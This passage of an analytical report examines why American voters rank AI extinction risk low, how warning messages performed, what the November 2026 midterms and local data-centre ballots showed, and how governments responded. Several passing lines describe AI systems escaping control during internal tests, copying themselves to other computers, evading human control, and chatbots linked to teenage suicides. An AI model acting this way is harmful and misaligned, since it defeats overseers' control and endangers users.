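Persuading more people would hardly help her. Winning over all 100 undecided voters would add only one vote, making 8 against 10, if they cared as little as the existing supporters. Raising the share of supporters who vote on the issue from 1% to 2% would produce 14 votes without persuading anyone new, and about 1.4% would be enough to draw level. A warning that leaves support unchanged could still matter politically if it makes a few existing supporters care much more.

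The polls don't show whether supporters or opponents of AI regulation care more about the issue, though there is a hint that supporters may. Democratic voters are more likely than Republican voters to favour stricter rules, and in Pew's October poll 54% of Democratic voters called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34% of Republican voters. However, Saad reports that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did in 2026, so the difference may have little to do with AI. Some voters who call AI very important might also want less regulation of it.

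In spring 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Among them, 93% chose inflation and the cost of living, and 6% chose AI or data centres. These staff advise members of Congress on where to spend their time, so their guess about voters could hold a bill back even if it was wrong. They answered before the summer's break-in and warnings, and may have changed their minds since.

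Campaigners can also look for the people most likely to act. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries in 2025 and sorted the public into 20 groups by where people placed themselves between 15 pairs of opposing statements. They recommend focusing on two. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people across the five countries, use AI a lot but fear for their own white-collar jobs. "World Guardians", about 31 million, are older, more affluent and socially progressive, and 60% of them think there is too little regulation of AI. Both groups vote and take part in civic action more than average, which makes them promising recruits, though they may not yet choose candidates based on AI.

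### Five explanations for the low ranking

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public: people have no personal experience of the danger, avoid thinking about death, and underestimate exponential growth. They acknowledge that they drew on research on other subjects and have no experiments showing that these reasons apply to AI. Polls suggest that people may also see other problems as more pressing or feel there is nothing they can do.

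Personal experience matters because people remember information better, and engage with it more, when they can relate it to their own lives, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. Unlike paying for groceries, an AI takeover is something nobody has lived through, and people who try to picture one may think of a film.

Polls on the national debt show something similar. *Inflation Tops US Voter Concerns, National Debt Near The Bottom* (Rowland, 2026) reports an October survey that asked 2,527 registered voters to pick their top three issues from a list of 21. Inflation was a top issue for 46%, while only 13% chose the debt and government spending, in a year when the federal deficit reached about $2 trillion. Karlyn Bowman, who has studied public opinion since the 1970s, told Rowland that everyone feels price increases, but people don't think about the debt in their daily lives.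 The risk of extinction from AI is similarly abstract.

Direct experience can change priorities quickly, but the change can fade, as it did with terrorism. In the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, 46% of Americans named terrorism as their top concern. GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026) reports that by August 2026 fewer than 1% did.

The lack of experience is probably the best supported of the five explanations, although the support comes from comparisons with other issues. One apparent exception is the film *The Day After*, which Trippenbach and colleagues say changed opinion about a nuclear war that had never happened. They attribute the change to viewers' knowledge of the pictures of Hiroshima and to many viewers' memories of the Second World War. But the film hardly changed people's views on nuclear weapons, so it may not be an exception.

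The argument about death relies on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death cause deep anxiety and that people control this anxiety by defending their self-esteem and existing beliefs. Someone who hears that AI could kill everyone might dismiss the claim because it is frightening.

Experiments on AI warnings don't fit well with the idea that people avoid thinking about death, because participants usually rated the danger higher after a warning. Perhaps the avoidance happens earlier, when people at home scroll past the headline. Yet Trippenbach and colleagues report intense public interest in teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, so people evidently do read about death when the story concerns a particular child.

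Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapid self-improvement feel unrealistic and people dismiss them. Exponential growth is growth by a constant factor, such as doubling every six months. Suppose a system starts at 1 on some measure of ability and reaches 2 after six months. Someone who expects it to keep adding 1 every six months will predict 11 after five years, but if it keeps doubling, it will reach 1,024. Experiments on other subjects have found that even highly educated people make this kind of mistake, including some who know about it.

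Nobody has tested whether people who understand exponential growth better worry more about AI. There is some reason to doubt that misunderstanding it explains much, because most Americans already say that AI is developing too fast, though they may underestimate how fast it will develop later. A person who understands exponential growth can also doubt that AI will keep growing that way, as some researchers do.

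AI had to compete with other problems for the public's attention in 2026. War with Iran had driven up fuel prices, and Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) found that the share of Americans who were very concerned about gas and energy prices rose from 43% in January to 74% in early October. "We can barely afford anything," a 65-year-old Democrat in Georgia said in KSAT's *Frustrated with Trump, voters overwhelmingly want change in Washington* (2026). In the same Pew survey, half of the public was very concerned about AI's role in the economy, about as many as were very concerned about people being unable to find jobs, yet few people name AI as their top issue.

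Even a war can become a lower priority for the public without becoming more popular. *Americans most concerned about inflation and cost of living* (Butler) reports that the share of respondents in Marquette University Law School surveys who named the Iran war as their top concern fell from 24% in April to 10% in July. Over the same months, respondents became less convinced that the United States was achieving its goals in Iran.

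But competition from other issues can't be the whole explanation. Pew's survey rated each issue separately, so AI could have scored high without beating any other issue, but it still came 11th of 16. It also ranked low in the five-country survey of June 2025, months before the war began. There are always other problems, and some, such as illness and the price of food, never go away.

The last explanation is that people see nothing they can do about the risk. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, spoke to the Associated Press about self-driving trucks and *Terminator*, the film in which machines try to wipe out humanity. Daily Sabah's *Americans across party lines want AI kept under human control* quotes him as saying, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." In the poll that prompted the interview, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the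 government to keep AI under human control.

People may not see voting as a way to change AI policy. When Daniller and colleagues asked which party people agreed with on 12 areas of policy, 51% said "neither" on AI. The next highest share saying "neither" was 33%, on the budget deficit. A voter who agrees with neither party on AI has little reason to base her vote on it, however frightened she is. If this is why few people make AI a priority, that could change quickly if the parties took clearly different positions, even without new warnings from researchers.

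Opponents of a data centre have a more obvious target. They can go to a council meeting or vote against the official who approved the building. Pew found that 61% of voters dislike political leaders who support building data centres near them, and only 8% like such leaders. The comparison doesn't settle which explanation is right, because a data centre is also nearby, visible and expensive for its neighbours. No study has measured how much each of the five explanations contributes, and they may reinforce one another.

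### Searches and messages

Trippenbach and colleagues support their case against extinction warnings with evidence about what people search for online and which messages people say would make them act.

Trippenbach and colleagues looked at Google searches worldwide from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" rose from a very low base to a peak in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement. The British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 had little effect. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero even after the statement, and rose noticeably only in late August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and his use of a chatbot. Searches for "AI extinction" also rose a little then, which the researchers consider a side effect of interest in the suicide.

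This is weak evidence about public opinion. Google reports searches relative to the busiest point on a chart, so a large peak for one phrase makes the others look flat. Someone who read about the statement and then looked up Geoffrey Hinton would not be counted under any of the three phrases. People can also want regulation without searching for it, as the polls from 2023 show. Trippenbach and colleagues call the data illustrative and say that search patterns are volatile and don't necessarily predict whether people will mobilise. The data do suggest that the 2023 statement did not prompt many people to look for information about rules, though its supporters might have hoped it would.

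The message test is more informative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. They used maximum difference scaling, in which each person saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person did this 15 times and saw each message about three times. This method avoids the main problem with ratings, which is that people can give every message a high score.

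| Theme | Result |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average score |
| Children | Also high, and the most consistent across its three messages |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest |
| Inequality | More often among the least persuasive |
| Mental health | More often among the least persuasive, mainly because of one message |
| Existential risk | Lowest average score |

The poor result for mental health came mostly from one of its three messages, which was about AI as a good therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average would have been about zero, meaning that people chose the other two messages as most and least persuasive almost equally often. Three different messages about extinction might likewise have done better or worse.

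According to the abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. People over 65 with adult children responded most to messages about jobs and children, while messages about weapons of mass destruction did best with Trump voters and the oldest people.

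The method also shows only which messages people prefer, not whether the messages work. Suppose a man would be 60% likely to sign a petition after a message about jobs and 58% likely after one about extinction. He would pick the jobs message every time he saw the two together, so the extinction message would score very badly despite being almost as effective. Only a randomised experiment that counted signatures could measure the messages' effects.

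In their focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So the theme with the highest score may not produce much political action either. The test also took place almost a year before Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face break-in, events that may have made extinction seem less abstract. The test is still the most direct comparison of the themes so far, and a campaigner with time for only one message would be sensible to choose jobs or children.

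### Whether to campaign on something else

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to talk about jobs and children so that people will demand rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. In their example, anger about suicides linked to chatbots could lead to compulsory safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for companies and protection for whistleblowers. Governments could later use the same laws and agencies against larger dangers. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this with environmental policy, in which separate concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually came together.

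But rules about jobs or children may do nothing to prevent extinction. A law requiring chatbots to check users' ages would not stop a system from escaping during an internal test, before it has any users. Compensation for redundant workers would not slow the development of superintelligence. Even a law requiring safety tests could be too narrow, since a test for whether a chatbot encourages self-harm does not show whether it can copy itself to another computer.

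Trippenbach and colleagues concede much of this. They write that campaigns could stall at parental controls or content warnings, which might calm the public without giving governments any real capacity to regulate AI. The industry could also portray the whole subject as a moral panic. They say that campaigners must deliberately connect each everyday harm to wider regulation. But that means bringing up the larger danger at some point, and the message test doesn't show how people would respond then.

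Support for rules about jobs also depends on what happens to jobs. Social Europe (2026) reports on a survey by researchers at four institutions, including the Politecnico di Torino and the University of Sussex, of 24,493 people in Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Norway, Poland, Sweden, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The interviews took place well before the warnings of 2026, in spring 2024 according to the article's summary and in 2024 and 2025 according to its main text.

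Majorities in all 11 countries wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain. Respondents also said how strictly governments should regulate AI that replaces workers in three situations. Support for strict regulation was highest when companies cut jobs without making more profit, lower when profits rose, and lowest when AI also created new jobs. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but new jobs reduced support for strict rules across the political spectrum.

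This is a problem for anyone who hopes to reduce the risk of extinction by campaigning on unemployment. If AI puts millions out of work, the campaign may succeed. But if AI creates as many jobs as it destroys, the public may lose interest in strict rules just as AI becomes more powerful and, if the researchers are right, more dangerous. The survey measured support, not how important people consider the issue, so it doesn't show whether the issue would decide their vote in any of these situations.

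Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms, so one organisation could probably campaign on both. It would still have to decide which to mention first, and the choice might depend on the audience's age, because young adults were less put off by extinction in the message test than older adults were.

In October 2026, Reuters quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, as saying that a concern was "not top of mind for most Americans, nor should it be." He was more likely talking about the race with China than about extinction, because the remark comes straight after Trump's argument that regulation would let China overtake the United States. Kokotajlo said it was more pressing that AI could take people's jobs or threaten human health and safety, and the second concern is broad enough to include extinction.

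## What voters did in the November 2026 US elections

Americans elected a new Congress on 3 November 2026, eight weeks after Coxon resigned, and Democrats won both chambers. On the same day, opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local contests about them. Campaigners soon claimed both results as a verdict on AI. Voters clearly showed that they don't want data centres nearby, but it is much less clear that AI changed many votes for Congress, and hardly any of the evidence is about extinction.

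### One exit poll under several names

Researchers conduct exit polls by interviewing voters at polling places and, now, in the weeks before an election. In the 2026 national exit poll, 23% of voters said "AI and data centers" were crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* attributes the 56% total to NBC. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) puts the total at over half, and Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) cites a nationwide poll with the same finding.

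These three findings are probably not independent. In 2025 the research firm SSRS ran both the poll behind CNN's exit-poll results (Edwards-Levy, 2025, *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump*) and the AP Voter Poll for the Associated Press (WHYY, 2025, *In Election 2025, the economy’s still the main thing*). In 2026 the AP poll covered more than 100,000 voters in all 50 states (WHYY, 2026, *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups that shifted toward Trump*), and CBS describes the same mix of interviews at polling places and in the preceding weeks. AP and CBS also found the same two top issues when voters had to pick one. In the AP poll, about four in ten chose the economy and three in ten chose the state of democracy (PBS News, 2026, *AP Voter Poll*). This doesn't prove that every outlet used the same interviews in 2026, but it would be a mistake to treat their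 matching figures as independent confirmation of one another.

The question asked about "AI and data centers" together. A respondent could call the issue crucial because their electricity bill had doubled or because they feared superintelligence. CBS News reports the result as being about "AI data centers". Nobody can tell how much of the 56% reflects concern about each subject, let alone how many respondents were thinking of extinction.

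More voters gave high ratings to corruption and the cost of living than the 56% who did so for AI. About 90% called corruption crucial or major, and about 90% said the same of the cost of living, which matches the summary in CBS News (2026). Since 56% and 90% add up to 146%, at least 46% of voters must have rated both AI and the cost of living highly. That is at least four-fifths of those who rated AI highly, and no more than about a tenth of all voters could have rated AI highly but not the cost of living.

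Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) reports that 55% of voters in Ohio, 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. The Ohio figure is surprising because the state held about half of all the local data-centre votes and had a Senate race that the Democrat fought largely on the subject, yet its voters gave AI about as much weight as voters in the other two states. Perhaps people everywhere had already heard plenty about data centres, or perhaps many voters will call almost any serious issue a major factor when asked about it.

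### A poll with AI in last place

A week after the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan gave a very different figure in a Newsweek webinar. He said that when his firm, Cygnal, polled voters about what drove their decision, AI was "the bottom option at one percent" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Newsweek's account gives neither the wording of the question nor the number of people polled. Buchanan's phrase suggests that voters chose from a list, but it doesn't show whether they could choose more than one answer.

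A better-documented poll gave nearly the same result. The Cato Institute reports that an October poll by the New York Times and Siena found that less than 1% of the electorate considered AI and data centres the most important issue in deciding their vote for Congress. Like the exit poll question, this one covered both AI and data centres, so leaving out data centres can't explain the difference between 1% and 56%.

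Both results can be accurate, since a rating and a forced choice measure different things. For example, a nurse in Columbus might vote for the Democrat because groceries cost too much, but also oppose the data centre planned near her home and be glad that her candidate does too. The exit poll would probably count her among the 56%, but Cygnal would record her under the cost of living. Many voters must have been like her, since nearly everyone in the exit poll gave prices a high rating.

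Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, and respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and pharmaceutical companies. But few had chosen a candidate because they wanted action on AI.

### How many votes the issue could have moved

Voters who called AI and data centres crucial backed Democratic candidates for the House of Representatives by 66% to 31%. This margin is easy to overstate as evidence that the issue helped Democrats win.

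Out of 10,000 voters, 2,300 called the issue crucial. Of these, 1,518 voted Democratic and 713 voted Republican, a Democratic lead of 805 votes, or about 8 points of the whole electorate, which would decide most close races. Most of these people would have voted the same way if nobody had mentioned AI, so the lead doesn't measure how many votes the issue won. Democrats were already more likely to be angry about data centres, so a group of voters who cared about data centres would have leaned Democratic anyway.

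The issue's effect on the result depends on how many people switched parties because of it. If one in ten of the 2,300 voted Democratic because of the issue and would otherwise have voted Republican, that would be 230 people, or 2.3% of all voters. Each switch would subtract a vote from the Republicans and add one to the Democrats, so the gap between the parties would change by 4.6 points. Without the issue, the group would still have favoured Democrats, by 1,288 votes to 943.

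One in ten is an assumption, and the exit poll can't confirm it. If Cygnal's 1% means one voter in a hundred, that would be 100 of the 10,000, and some of those presumably wanted more data centres or would have voted the same way regardless. A voter can also switch over an issue she ranks second or third, so 1% isn't a strict upper limit, and even a half-point shift decides some races.

The Conversation (2026) makes the best case that the issue did win votes. The survey researchers who wrote it questioned a nationally representative sample of 1,000 adults in August. Of those who opposed a data centre in their community, 48% intended to vote for the local Democratic candidate for the House and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to favour Democrats after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics.

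That adjustment helps because it compares opponents of data centres with otherwise similar people who don't oppose them. But it can't show which opinion came first. Someone who turned against Donald Trump over the Iran war may have stopped believing him about data centres, which he promoted. Only a panel survey running through the year could have shown whether people turned against data centres before they turned against Republicans.

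Most Republican voters opposed having a new data centre in their area, according to CBS News, yet they predominantly voted for Republican candidates. So for most of these voters, the issue did not outweigh party.

Another, simpler explanation is that the election was a referendum on Trump, as CBS News (2026) calls it. Most voters said that his tariffs had hurt the economy, that his immigration measures had gone too far and that attacking Iran was wrong. Majorities of women, Latinos and young people said the cost of living was crucial to their vote, and all three groups moved back towards the Democrats after shifting towards Trump in 2024. A swing like this would have helped elect many candidates who had never mentioned AI.

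### Forty-one local votes on data centres

In local contests in ten states, voters decided on data centre measures directly, separately from candidates and other issues. Mills reports that they approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 proposals that would have allowed or encouraged construction. The only exception to this opposition was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule requiring public hearings before the approval of large industrial projects, including data centres of about 100 megawatts. This was a modest victory for the industry, because voting against mandatory hearings is not the same as supporting a data centre.

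Other outlets give different totals, probably because trackers differ on what counts as a separate measure about data centres. Engadget counted 45 measures, and WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) repeats a count of 47. For example, WOWO's 18 communities in Ohio would match the Cato Institute's 21 measures there if Wilmington's four zoning changes counted separately and every other community had one measure.

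| Place | Question on the ballot | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trenton, Ohio | Ban on data centres above 25 megawatts | 80% for the ban | WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) |
| Perry, Ohio | New restrictions | 87% for them | WVXU |
| Upper Sandusky, Ohio | Ban within the city | Nearly 77% for the ban | WOWO |
| Wilmington, Ohio | Four zoning changes to allow data centres | About 80% against each | WOWO |
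| Piqua, Ohio | Ban within the city | Two to one for the ban | WOWO |
| Joliet, Illinois | New restrictions | Nearly 80% for them | Capital B |

Piqua's voters went further and removed three city commissioners, including the mayor and vice mayor, who had approved a data centre for Meta a year earlier. Few national politicians have faced such direct consequences for a decision about AI.

The margins were large and consistent. Capital B puts the combined vote against data centres at 77%. The subject divides the parties in Washington, but Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke at the Newsweek webinar, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed restrictions.

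But the places that voted were not typical of the country. Residents had put more than half of the measures on the ballot themselves, usually because they already faced a data centre project or feared one. In Ohio, a statewide coalition helped more than a dozen communities write their measures. A town that wanted a data centre had no reason to hold a vote on banning them. In the national survey in August, 65% of adults opposed construction in their community, which is still a large majority but clearly smaller than 77%.

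The measures were also milder than many reports suggested. Capital B, for example, writes that voters outside Harwood banned construction or halted all planned facilities. According to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), many measures apply only to facilities above a certain size, often 25 megawatts, or only for a limited time, such as 180 days. Others require consent from voters or local officials. State law often protects projects that already have approval, and WVXU expects most Ohio projects with permits or under construction to go ahead.

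### How much of this was about extinction

The August survey asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, which gives a better idea of their motives than a list of reasons would.

| Reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment, including water supplies | 28% |
| Harm to quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
| Broad distrust of AI and its industry | 13% |
| Higher bills for electricity and water | 10% |

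Only the distrust category resembles the researchers' warnings. One person in it wanted AI better regulated and "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", as an AI safety researcher might. Others who distrust the industry may be thinking of privacy, layoffs or billionaires, so the share motivated by fear of extinction is probably well below 13%. The interviews took place before Coxon's thread, however, and a later survey might have found a higher share.

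Reports from the campaigns are similar. Isabel Nissley, who covered the Ohio measures for WVXU, heard complaints about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and officials who kept projects secret. Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Capital B that people kept bringing up utility bills and data centres when he knocked on their doors. Angela Huffman of Farm Action, who helped lead the opposition in Upper Sandusky, says she does not oppose AI in general. Neighbours would have raised many of the same objections to a steelworks.

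Warnings about extinction may contribute indirectly to opposition to data centres by making people a little more suspicious of everything to do with AI. CBS News found that voters who think AI does more harm than good opposed data centres in their community, while those who think it will help society were more open to them. Persily argued that AI executives' public warnings about job losses and other risks had added to people's anxiety, and that this influenced how they saw data centres. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether companies would use them for surveillance.

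Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas, Michigan and several congressional districts, said voters felt that the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control", but were not angry about any one thing AI had done. Researchers also fear a loss of control, but they mean that machines could take decisions away from all of humanity. The voters were talking about their own lives, and the younger union members among them were worried about their careers.

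A Gallup poll released in May, before the Hugging Face break-in, *Pacing the Frontier* and Coxon, found that most Americans already had concerns about data centres near them. Those later events and warnings may have strengthened the opposition, but they did not start it. The restrictions do little to reduce the risk of extinction, since a company that can't build in Trenton can build somewhere else. Cato points out that Google announced a $15 billion expansion of data centres in Malaysia.

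### What candidates said and who paid

Jon Ossoff, the Democratic senator from Georgia, included the extinction warning in his victory speech, which made him one of the most prominent politicians to use it around the election. A victory speech shows what a senator wants to be known for in his next term, but it isn't evidence that the warning helped him win. Candidates who expect an argument to win votes normally make it before election day.

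During the campaign, Democrats mostly talked about data centres instead. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, called his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Governor Greg Abbott in Texas, also made them a central theme. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that the tracking firm AdImpact counted $311 million in spending on ads that mentioned AI data centres, in 137 races across 42 states. Democrats accounted for $234 million of this and Republicans for $71 million.

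Those ads may have worked. The same article describes a post-election poll by Hart Research in which voters in battleground districts preferred Democrats to Republicans on data centres by 21 points, after neither party had an advantage in August. However, Climate Power, which campaigns for clean energy and wants Congress to regulate data centres, released the results and chose what to emphasise. People who have just voted Democratic may say that Democrats are better on almost any issue. We also can't infer from a party's advantage on an issue how many votes it won, and the poll was about data centres, not controlling superintelligence.

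In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three in five in each state, including majorities of Republicans, agreed that AI could eventually threaten humanity's survival (Common Dreams, 2026). Data for Progress ran the poll with Guardrails Action, a group that wants strong regulation of AI. Candidates could have repeated the researchers' warning to these voters without sounding absurd. But electricity costs were easier to campaign on, because voters get a bill every month and a senator can promise to make data centres pay for their own power.

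Companies and investors also spent heavily. Leading the Future, a political network whose backers include Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, said at its launch in August 2025 that it had about $100 million in backing, according to Mills. By early October 2026, super PACs with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic had spent more than $55 million, according to Common Dreams. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The two companies have taken different positions on regulation, so the $55 million doesn't measure how much the industry spent to prevent regulation.

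Elon Musk spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and candidates who favour AI, which Capital B calls the most any individual donor has contributed in one election cycle. Republicans still lost both chambers of Congress, but Musk had many political aims besides AI, so the result is weak evidence of how voters see AI. In the local contests, a group called Data Center Resistance claims that technology companies and their allies outspent residents by about 100 to 1. The group has an obvious reason to exaggerate, and the true ratio may have been much lower, but the projects failed despite the companies' spending.

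The number of winning candidates each AI group backed is hard to interpret, because groups on every side like to back candidates who will probably win anyway. Leading the Future's affiliates supported both Democrats and Republicans, so they were bound to have allies in the new Congress whatever voters thought about AI. A close race would be more revealing if one side paid for ads about AI safety, the other paid for ads against regulation, and pollsters surveyed the same voters before and after.

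The money may have annoyed people more than it persuaded them. In the three-state poll, about 85% were concerned about AI companies and technology executives spending money to influence the midterms, compared with roughly 72% for AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobbying group. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate helped by AI-backed super PACs. However, people often say this about unpopular donors and then vote for their party's candidate without checking who the donors are. Guardrails Action also had an interest in the result, since it was urging candidates to refuse the money.

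### The argument over a mandate

Several campaigners see a mandate in these results. Elizabeth Bast, who runs Oil Change Action, counted "unchecked data center expansion" among the parts of Trump's agenda that voters had rejected, and said the new Congress must listen to them. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the local votes in calling for a national ban on data centres, according to the Cato Institute. Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, told the Newsweek webinar that AI was only beginning to drive election cycles and that Congress should "go big", with a federal agency to evaluate AI systems before companies release them. He did not claim that AI had decided the election.

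The doubters come from different parts of politics. Mamo, a Democrat, was wary of reading a national mandate into the local votes, because some parts of the country want the investment. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation, calls AI a factor in the election but not a defining issue, and thinks each community should decide about its own land. Buchanan's 1% also suggests that AI was not a defining issue. Cato and Buchanan, who works for Republicans, might be expected to play down a backlash against the AI industry, but Mamo's side had just benefited from it.

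The claim of a mandate is sound in the towns that voted. If Trenton's council refuses a large data centre, it is doing what 80% of voters there asked for. That mandate does not extend to a national ban. Most Americans oppose construction near their homes, but a homeowner in Joliet may be happy for Nevada to have the data centre and the tax revenue. The local ballots covered only local construction, and very few voters chose their member of Congress mainly over AI.

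The election is even weaker evidence of a mandate for rules meant to prevent extinction. No measure on the ballot proposed safety tests, a treaty or a pause in training more powerful systems, and the exit-poll question mentioned none of them. Earlier polls found that many voters would support such rules, but a member of Congress who claims a mandate to pass them is reading her own priorities into votes about prices, Trump and, at most, data centres. Infrastructure for America, an industry group, evidently drew the same conclusion about voters' anger, since it responded to the local defeats with a voluntary pledge on transparency, community investment and the strain on local power and water supplies.

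As election day approached, many Republican candidates for Congress stopped defending unrestricted data centre construction, according to The Conversation. Mamo noted that Abbott in Texas and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had also become more sceptical of data centres. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, so changing position did not guarantee victory. Mamo had not seen either man's private polling, but he took their shifts as a sign that they felt public pressure.

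## What governments did after the warnings

A month after the election, Congress had still not passed a law to keep powerful AI systems under human control. Its members had drafted stricter bills than ever before, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear agreement on what a final bill should contain. Some states and companies had gone further. Much of this came soon after the researchers' warnings, but also soon after the Hugging Face break-in and a change of majority, and lawmakers had begun several of the bills before Coxon resigned.

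### When policy follows opinion

Political scientists generally find that public opinion influences policy, especially on issues people care about. *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003), Paul Burstein's review of 30 studies, found that opinion affected policy about three-quarters of the time that researchers had measured its influence, and that the effect was substantial at least a third of the time. The effect was stronger on issues that mattered more to the public. But researchers mostly study issues that pollsters ask about often, and people tend to care about those already, so the average effect across all laws is probably smaller.

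*The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, 2012) compared public opinion with law on 39 policies across the American states. A state was more likely to have a policy if more of its residents wanted it, yet state law matched the majority's view only about half the time. Both findings can be true if legislators need more than a bare majority of public support before they act. If states adopted a rule only when 70% of residents supported it, a state with 75% support would have the rule and a state with 60% support wouldn't, even though most of its residents wanted it. Law and opinion matched more often on salient issues.

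Pepper Culpepper argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that businesses have more influence over policy when voters pay little attention to an issue. He examines how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan set their rules on corporate takeovers. Company managers usually got the rules they preferred, because voters were not watching and politicians relied on the managers' expertise. When an issue angers the public, as executive pay has, politicians risk losing votes and lobbyists find it harder to get their way. Culpepper's evidence comes from case studies, so he gives no figure for how much public attention it takes to weaken lobbyists' influence.

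If these researchers are right, the polls on AI suggest that government action will be slow and partial. Most Americans want regulation but few make it their top priority, so legislators risk little by disappointing them, and companies can influence whatever laws pass.

### After the warnings of 2023

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. On 21 July, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their systems before release, but the promises were voluntary. Four days later, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei described the dangers to the Senate subcommittee.

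Legislators also introduced many more AI bills. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, without producing a comprehensive law. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, over five times as many as the year before, and 14 became law. Many of those dealt with specific uses, such as police work and faked political advertisements. ChatGPT, which made AI widely familiar, could explain the increase as easily as the warnings could.

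Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. Its stated reasons were fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and threats to national security, and it did not mention extinction. But it listed the ability to evade human control as one sign of a dangerous model, so the researchers' fears had evidently reached the people who drafted it. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Most Americans favoured AI regulation when Biden signed the order, and most still did in 2025 polls.

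The clearest case of a politician rejecting a popular rule is in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047 on 29 September 2024. Under the bill, developers whose models cost more than $100 million to train would have had to adopt safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down. Hinton and Bengio supported it, as did between 59% and 70% of Californians in three polls that the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute commissioned in the summer of 2024. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, described it differently in its own poll and found 28% in favour and 46% against. The veto followed opposition from large technology companies, as Social Europe notes. Newsom said the bill covered only the most expensive models, however they were used, and could give the public a false sense of security.

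Culpepper's account only partly fits the veto. National newspapers covered the bill and Elon Musk endorsed it, so the politics were not quiet. But Newsom could not run for governor again, and there was no sign that many Californians would base their votes on the issue.

A year later, on 29 September 2025, Newsom signed a narrower law, Senate Bill 53, which followed a report by experts he had asked for advice after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents but, unlike the vetoed bill, doesn't require them to be able to shut a model down. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's control. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in carrying out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere.

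Other states followed with their own binding laws, which Tam summarises in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Connecticut's law is more limited, covering internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. These provisions are close to what the 2024 letter *A Right to Warn* proposed, but that doesn't prove that Connecticut's legislators were responding to it.

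### After the warnings of September 2026

When Coxon resigned, a federal AI law was unlikely to pass soon. A week later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that Trump remained opposed to regulation. Lawmakers were about to go home to campaign, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, described the window for action before the midterms as "essentially shut", though a few senators were still trying.

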